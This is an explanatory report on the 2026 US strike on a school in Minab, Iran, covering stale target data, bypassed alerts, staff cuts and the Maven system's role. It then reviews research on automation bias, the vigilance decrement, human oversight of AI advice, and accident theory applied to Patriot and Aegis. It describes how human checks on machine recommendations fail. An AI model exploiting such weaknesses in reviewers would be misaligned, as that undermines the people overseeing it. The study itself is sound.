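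An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. Nothing connected that tool to the military's official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

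The strike reportedly relied on seven-year-old images. If so, their age cannot fully explain the mistake, because a football pitch visible in 2018 should also have appeared in an image from 2019. Either nobody looked closely at the images, or somebody looked and trusted the label.

The military also had warnings that the data were old. Alerts in its target-development platform told users to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to the CNN report summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

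Other checks may not have taken place. American targeting doctrine includes an optional step called vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Reviewers would normally also look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it is not known whether anyone did.

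The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff whose job was to look for civilians. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and eventually assigned about 200 people to it. After Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025, about 90% of that work ended, former staff told ProPublica. Central Command cut its team from ten people to one, although it refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. According to the partisan newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site.

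Under the earlier plan, this staff would have spent months mapping civilian life around likely targets and updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked on the programme until the cuts and is now a vocal critic of the administration, said that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. His former colleagues would have had a good chance of catching the error, though nobody can be sure they would have, because the school was on public maps and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Critics of the programme had argued that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

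All of this happened under heavy pressure to strike quickly. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. American forces struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

### Two explanations

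Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame, not AI. They meant the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. The Minab compound was probably a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

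In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation who named a broader set of causes: flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. According to Erfan's summary of the report, Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some of Central Command's staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. O'Connor also cites several media reports in which American officials mention overreliance on AI.

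Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets independently, according to another Bloomberg article cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Both accounts could be true if Maven gave a high rank to a site that people had put on the target list years earlier.

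### Why both explanations can be right

Suppose an officer prepares a strike on the compound by hand. To decide where each missile should hit, the officer has to open an image, find the buildings and work out what each one is for. The officer may notice the football pitch while doing this, even though nobody asked for a search for schools.

Suppose a program correctly copies the coordinates, the description and the munition from the database, so the officer can approve the strike within a minute without opening the image. The program has removed the task during which a person might have noticed an error in the data. No procedure mentions that check because it was only a by-product of the old work, so nobody notices that it is gone.

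Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence about Minab, but brought it into decisions at great speed and scale, with fewer opportunities to verify it. Albergotti's sources can therefore be right about where the error came from, and the investigators can be right about one reason it went uncorrected. The claim that AI could have found the school is also consistent with this account, because it concerns a check that the military could have run but apparently did not.

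Palantir's reply is also consistent with the investigators' account. If Maven's job did not include finding faults in the data, then the staff who expected a warning were relying on a check that did not exist. They would have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. Like the sailors on USS John S. McCain, they were wrong about what their machine was doing. Palantir may have built what the Pentagon ordered, but somebody still had to tell the users what the program did not check.

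The bypassed alerts complicate this account because they show that some software did warn about old data. The staff who trusted Maven and the commanders who dismissed the alerts may have been different people, and the reports do not make clear how the alerts related to Maven. The alerts may also have been too general to help. Common Dreams, summarising CNN, reports that they warned that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed new vetting. An alert that applies to many targets gives a commander a reason to slow down, but no reason to single out one of them. By CNN's account, the commanders decided not to slow down.

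Nobody can say whether a slower review would have saved the school. People had already examined the building several times without correcting the entry. According to Albergotti, reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it. But slower preparation would have left time for the vetting the alerts called for. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

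The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch notes, and here an internet search would have raised a doubt. In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had told Congress in May that the case was "more complex than the average strike" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The base next door can explain why the compound was on the list, but a fenced-off school does not become a military target because it is beside a base.

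### Claude and the dispute over human approval

Early speculation about the strike focused on Claude. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, summarising documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. No public evidence shows that Claude processed the Minab record.

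Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time because it refused to remove safeguards that enforce its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", with major consequences for its business. According to Airwars, American forces reportedly kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran.

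A ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably not have stopped the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and Pentagon officials say commanders always do. If they are right, the strike had the human approval that such a ban is meant to preserve, but the ban would not ensure that the person who approves a strike knows what is in the building.

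### Checking after the strike

Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on military AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

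The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, it had finished the first two, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. An American official told him that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. Another source said that both could have happened at the same time. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information.

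An earlier case shows that records may reveal little about a program's part in a strike. In February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part, but later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the technology officer had described. Without a record of the program's part in a strike, investigators cannot tell whether a person overlooked something or the program never showed it.

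After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike. These additions suggest that the check Maven's users had expected was feasible, though they don't prove that the earlier version was defective.

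Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error it flags stays there until a person corrects it. The Pentagon has not said publicly which of the earlier checks failed. The outside general submitted a first version of his report in April, and in October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers were holding it back until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

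## How reliably do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Accident reports leave out the mistakes people caught in time. To measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, experimenters plant errors in its advice and count the corrections. They began in the 1990s with students at simulated cockpit displays and have since tested doctors, teachers and officer cadets.

### Errors of commission and omission

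Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The Patriot shootdowns involved errors of commission, and Maven's users may have made an error of omission with the Minab record.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about cockpit design. The details are in Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes in a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an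 automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

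On average, these students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can therefore doubt a machine in general and still fail to check it when it is wrong. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, although the correlation doesn't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

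The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89, but that score counts every event equally. If the six events the aid missed had been the dangerous ones, the students without it would have flown more safely.

### Why a more reliable machine can get weaker checks

People tend to check a machine less well when it is nearly always right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 proposals a day from a program that is wrong once in 100, and so sees two errors a day and keeps learning what they look like. If the program improves to one error in 10,000, the reviewer sees one every 50 working days and finds nothing in nearly all the checks in between.

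Watching for rare events is also hard in itself. People get worse at noticing them during long periods of watching, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began studying it in the laboratory in 1948. In one of his tests, people watched a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

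Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research* that more than 75 years of work have not settled why vigilance declines over time. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* divides the theories into those in which sustained attention uses up mental resources and those in which boredom lets the mind wander.

Part of the dispute is about what declines. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence an observer wants before reporting a target. A person who misses more targets may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. Early experiments supported each explanation. The person may also have stopped looking for a while. The rarity of targets appears to affect the criterion. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate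 review, people looked at a row of six disks every two seconds and reported whether one was larger. When larger disks were rare, people missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms.

Supervisors also lose the skills they need, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered factories, power plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching may be close to a beginner when they take over, at a time that calls for more skill than usual. The supervisor also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get that feel, but a supervisor who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to do so.

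Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". She also thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, might require the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice.

Her paper is an argument with a few supporting studies, and the "impossible task" is least convincing where checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, noticing a football pitch in a photograph of one building is much easier than choosing targets from thousands of buildings. Still, in an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

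A more reliable machine can do less harm even if people check it less well. If a program makes ten errors in 1,000 proposals and reviewers catch half, five get through. If a better program makes one error in 1,000 and reviewers miss it, one gets through. The danger arises when the program later gets worse, perhaps because it receives bad data, and the organisation still relies on reviewers to catch its errors.

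### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues examined that situation in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in November 2026. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, the system was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and 0% of the next three blocks of ten.

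As the AI's accuracy fell, the participants' fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants overrode 58% of the AI's errors there. Half of the participants had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and those unaided diagnoses did not get worse over the four blocks. Many participants therefore abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

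Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. The group that diagnosed first also became less confident in its initial diagnoses, although these were as accurate as before. Participants may have taken disagreement with the AI as evidence that they were wrong. The system's decline was faster and more complete than most real failures would be, which should have made it easier to notice, but participants heard only recordings and could not examine a patient.

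Wrong advice can have an even larger effect on experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists, along with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Because the system was simulated and its errors were planted, the experiment measured how much radiologists deferred to supposed AI advice. It cannot show how often a real product misleads them.

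Some of this deference is not specific to machines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of its five answers were correct, so that they could work out the fair mark. When the 5 was too low and the fair mark was 8, teachers who believed a colleague had given the 5 chose marks that were still 1.4 points away from 8 on average. The researchers estimate that attributing the 5 to an AI system increased this gap by 22%. The attribution made no clear difference when the 5 was too high and the fair mark was 2.

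### Experiments on military decisions

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in 2004 that automation bias can be worse in time-critical military decisions, because an operator who already has the computer's solution may not look for evidence against it. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent in the experiment, although it may have made the errors more severe. The number of cases was small.

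People can also defer to a machine when they have years to think. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. Officials accepted the system's figures and the unlikely conclusion that hundreds of managers were thieves.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, which had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Members of the public had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

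Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident in it. The differences are modest, though, and the survey included few experts, since only 25 participants answered both of its questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a person who switches to the right answer has used the advice well.

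A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test in May 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the other group, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all the rounds counted, including those with correct advice.

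The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. West Point's training may explain the difference, but so may its selection of students or the fact that the comparison group took the test three years earlier. The researchers, one of whom works at West Point, acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

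Neither experiment closely resembles combat. The cadets took a survey alone, for about 12 minutes, and earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course points. A missile crew has more practice and far more reason to care, which should help, but it also has to deal with fatigue, fear and rank, and its drills may teach it to trust the machine. The test measured only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether cadets would notice what a machine had failed to flag. About half of the advice was wrong, and a real system with that record would not stay in use for long. People watching a more accurate system would see errors much less often and might miss a larger share of them.

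### Rejecting advice that is right

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's sound advice in favour of their own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the correct angle and a pilot who tries to adjust it makes a crash more likely.

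The doctors in the heart-sound trial made this kind of error too. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the participants who could consult it were right only 81% of the time. They would have scored about the same if they had overruled the AI on one recording in ten, chosen at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%). The same problem can occur with current language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement.

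In the West Point study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of sound AI advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the comparison group's. Those figures are probably too high. The number of rounds is about what we would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected sound advice. The similarity between the groups is therefore weak evidence about whether training reduces aversion.

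Because both errors are harmful, the usual aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its accuracy in the situation justifies. A general instruction to trust the machine less would have helped the doctors in the last block but hurt them in the first.

### What training, experience and explanations change

Telling people to check a machine's instructions has done little to reduce errors. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the same simulated flights, alone or in pairs. She told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the order to verify nor the prompt significantly reduced errors.

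A lesson about automation bias itself worked better. Students who learned about both kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as the others, even though the lesson told them to watch the gauges when the aid was silent. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that people warned about AI errors pick up less of a system's bias.

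Experience with the task offers some protection, as it did for the radiologists, but even the most experienced of them got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Confidence with technology does not seem to offer the same protection, since the teachers who deferred most to the AI's harsh marks were younger, highly educated and comfortable with technology.

An AI system's explanations only sometimes help people catch its mistakes. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures meant to explain its reasoning did not significantly reduce that loss. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Cognitive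 reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Someone reviewing a proposed target would probably find a dated photograph of the building more useful than a paragraph on why the program classified it as a weapons store.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is a popular remedy, and *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. But it failed in the heart-sound trial, where participants who had diagnosed first were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the method does harm, but a good reason not to assume it works.

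### What a review adds to 1,000 proposals

Suppose a program makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but also rejects 5% of the sound proposals. Catching half is plausible, because the students in Skitka's first experiment resisted about a third of the wrong instructions and the doctors overrode 58% of the wrong diagnoses.

The reviewer catches five of the ten errors but also rejects 5% of the 990 sound proposals, or about 50. Only five of the roughly 55 rejections, about 9%, are correct. The review halves the number of errors but rejects about ten sound proposals for each error it catches.

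A commander may tell the reviewer to object less often after finding that ten out of eleven rejections were mistaken, or more often after looking into the five errors that got through. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what each order would do. The table assumes the theory's standard model, in which the evidence for sound and wrong proposals follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

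| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound proposals rejected, of 990 | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects less often, same skill | 2 | 6 | 24% |
| As described above | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Objects more often, same skill | 9 | 355 | 2.5% |
| More skill or better evidence | 9 | 50 | 15% |

A reviewer can catch nine errors just by becoming more suspicious, but only by rejecting more than a third of the sound proposals. To catch nine without rejecting so many sound proposals, the reviewer has to get better at telling them from faulty ones, through training, more time or better evidence.

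An organisation might instead add a second, equally skilled reviewer. If the two judge independently, the second catches half of the remaining five errors, leaving 2.5 on average, and rejects about 47 more sound proposals, but if both miss the same errors, all five remain.

Two people looking at the same screen are likely to miss many of the same things, and each may relax because the other is there. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, just as a real second reviewer would usually have other work. If nothing on the screen reveals five of the ten errors, having more people review that screen won't catch those five.

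## Was it the operator, the design or the organisation?

After the USS John S. McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and planned to replace the touch-screen throttles with physical ones, so it blamed both the operators and the design. Dismissing or retraining people helps only if a better crew would have avoided the accident. If the design misled the crew, the next crew will make the same mistake until engineers rebuild the controls. If the organisation was at fault, its leaders have to change staffing, the pace of operations and incentives, or the crew using the new controls will be tired too.

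There was evidence for all three. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the bridge crew was acutely fatigued, that ships in the Western Pacific were understaffed and sailing at a high tempo, and that the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors engineers about the steering system.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties of some systems make serious accidents inevitable, however careful the operators are.

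Perrow describes two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interact, and one with 100 parts has 4,950, so testers cannot try them all. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody can pause the process or find a substitute for a failed part. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetabling error can wait a few days to be fixed.

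Managers of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled have contradictory needs. They need central control and drilled responses because tight coupling leaves no time to debate, but they also need people on the spot who can work out what is happening and improvise, because the system is complex. Perrow thought no organisation could fully do both. Adding safety devices might not help either, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others.

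A group at Berkeley that included the political scientist Todd La Porte studied organisations that seemed to combine central command with local discretion. On American aircraft carriers, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a crowded deck, worked by a young crew with high turnover, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers found that who had authority depended on the situation. Officers gave the orders in routine work, but even the most junior sailor on deck could halt a landing if they saw danger. The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with the group, stressed habits of mind such as constant worry about failure and deference to whoever knows most. He described a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. His superiors diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day they commended him.

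This work became known as high-reliability theory. It implies that practice and culture can keep failures rare, whereas Perrow's theory implies that they can only delay failures.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear forces as his case. They were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had money, discipline and an excellent public record, with no accidental war or nuclear explosion. Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives.

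Sagan described a safety measure that could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. In the 1960s a B-52 bomber circled over the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base and a hydrogen bomb had detonated, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

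He also found that the military learned less from such events than high-reliability theory predicts, because the commands involved had reasons to keep them quiet or to blame junior staff. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations achieve good records and had never claimed that these organisations could not fail.

The record fits either view. Decades without an accidental nuclear explosion could be due to good practice or luck. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute because "inevitable" does not specify how often, so an accident every 10 years or every 10,000 years would satisfy it. The theories are more useful for deciding what to look for in a particular accident.

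### How the theories fit the cases

Ding considers the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 the best match for Perrow's normal accident theory. When Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. The designers may well not have foreseen this. But soldiers in Kuwait and Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, so by 2 April the more important failure was that nobody had passed the warning on, which high-reliability theory explains better. The Tornado case fits Perrow's theory only in part. The crew had about a minute, so the coupling was tight, but the Army's own tests had already shown that the computer could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

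The McCain accident is a difficult case for high-reliability theory, whose supporters want experienced people to be free to depart from routine when they see a problem. Commander Sanchez did this when he used the backup steering mode because he distrusted the automated functions, but he unknowingly removed a safeguard. A defender of the theory could answer that Sanchez lacked the expertise it requires, but the system's poor technical documentation would have made that expertise hard for anyone to acquire.

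The Minab strike hardly looks like a normal accident. The military had about seven years to correct one database entry. Its commanders then chose to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, after the Pentagon had cut the staff assigned to look for civilians. Coupling is therefore partly a decision. Commanders tighten it when they raise the tempo, and the Army loosened it when it gave Patriot a setting that requires an operator's consent to each launch.

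### Patriot and Aegis

Comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis is close to a natural experiment, because the two systems automate nearly the same tasks under different management. Kahn and colleagues made this comparison in November 2024 for a research centre at Georgetown University.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | By hand or automatic | By hand or by automatic rules, which the crew can switch on separately |
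| Human in the loop | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" rules: the system flags a threat and a sailor engages it |
| Human on the loop | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" rules: the system fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a sailor stops it |
| Default human role | Supervise the automatic mode, under Army guidance of 2002 | Several qualified sailors assess each track, even when the automation is on |
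| Training | Rote drills | Manuals that warn of equipment faults and stress the sailor's responsibility |

Aegis crews can also set the system's rules to suit the place and the threat. According to a reader's notes on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, crews know these rules intimately because they write and test them. This work is more like programming than monitoring, and it gives crews a reason to learn what the system will do.

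Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army biased its crews towards the machine and the Navy biased its crews towards human judgement, and that neither approach removes the risk. Their Navy example is USS Vincennes, whose crew misread correct data. They slightly overstate the case in writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft and a transponder code that military aircraft also use, and the crew still had to conclude from this that the aircraft was civilian.

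The month after they published, USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The accident fits their warning that no approach is safe, but not their picture of the Navy, because investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's written doctrine may favour human judgement, but a tired crew may not exercise it.

A 1991 Navy training manual quoted in the paper is also less reassuring than the paper suggests. It warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may be faulty and recommends getting other aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, it instructs the crew to "assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor can therefore follow the manual, doubt the equipment and still fire. It is unclear whether a similar rule applied aboard Gettysburg in 2024, and a 1991 manual cannot show what the Vincennes crew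 had learned by 1988.

The services' approaches differ partly because they do different work. The Army preferred the automatic mode largely because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide, whereas a cruiser also meets aircraft and ships that its crew can question by radio. There have been far too few accidents to show which approach is safer. But the comparison does show that people can have quite different jobs under the same degree of automation, and that the organisation decides what those jobs are.

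### Causes that date from the design stage

Both theories focus on the people who run a system once it is in service. Ding argues that many of the decisive choices come years earlier, when officials write the requirements and a contractor builds the software. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage.

Under the usual method, the waterfall model, officials specify what the software must do, the contractor designs and writes it, and users test it near the end, when it is too late and too expensive to change the basic design. Ding says this results in confusing screens, weaknesses that nobody discovers because the developers do not know how crews will use the system, and known faults that remain unfixed.

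The Patriot timing error at Dhahran in 1991 had both design and organisational causes. Technical specialists knew that the timing drifted during long operation and had already written a correction. They gave the correction low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

The Aegis case bears more directly on human control. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. He lost the argument, so an operator on Vincennes had to compare two altitude readings mentally during the battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

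Jaffe was recalling this decades later, after the accident had proved him right, so a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, is better evidence. Its staff finished their interviews in March 1988, four months before the shootdown. They found that the tests of Aegis were unrealistic because crews could work out roughly when and from where the mock attacks would come.

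As a contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force planned the flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The unit's programmers work in short cycles with the people who use their software. When the surge of flights overloaded the program, the programmers fixed it within 12 hours with advice from its users. Ding concedes that this was one mission and that a planning tool is not a weapon.

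An update that removes one fault can also make part of an operator's knowledge out of date, so training has to speed up along with development. The Boeing 737 Max shows this risk in civilian aviation. Boeing added software to the airliner that could push the nose down, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues point out that the pilots did not respond to the software as Boeing had assumed they would.

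### The moral crumple zone

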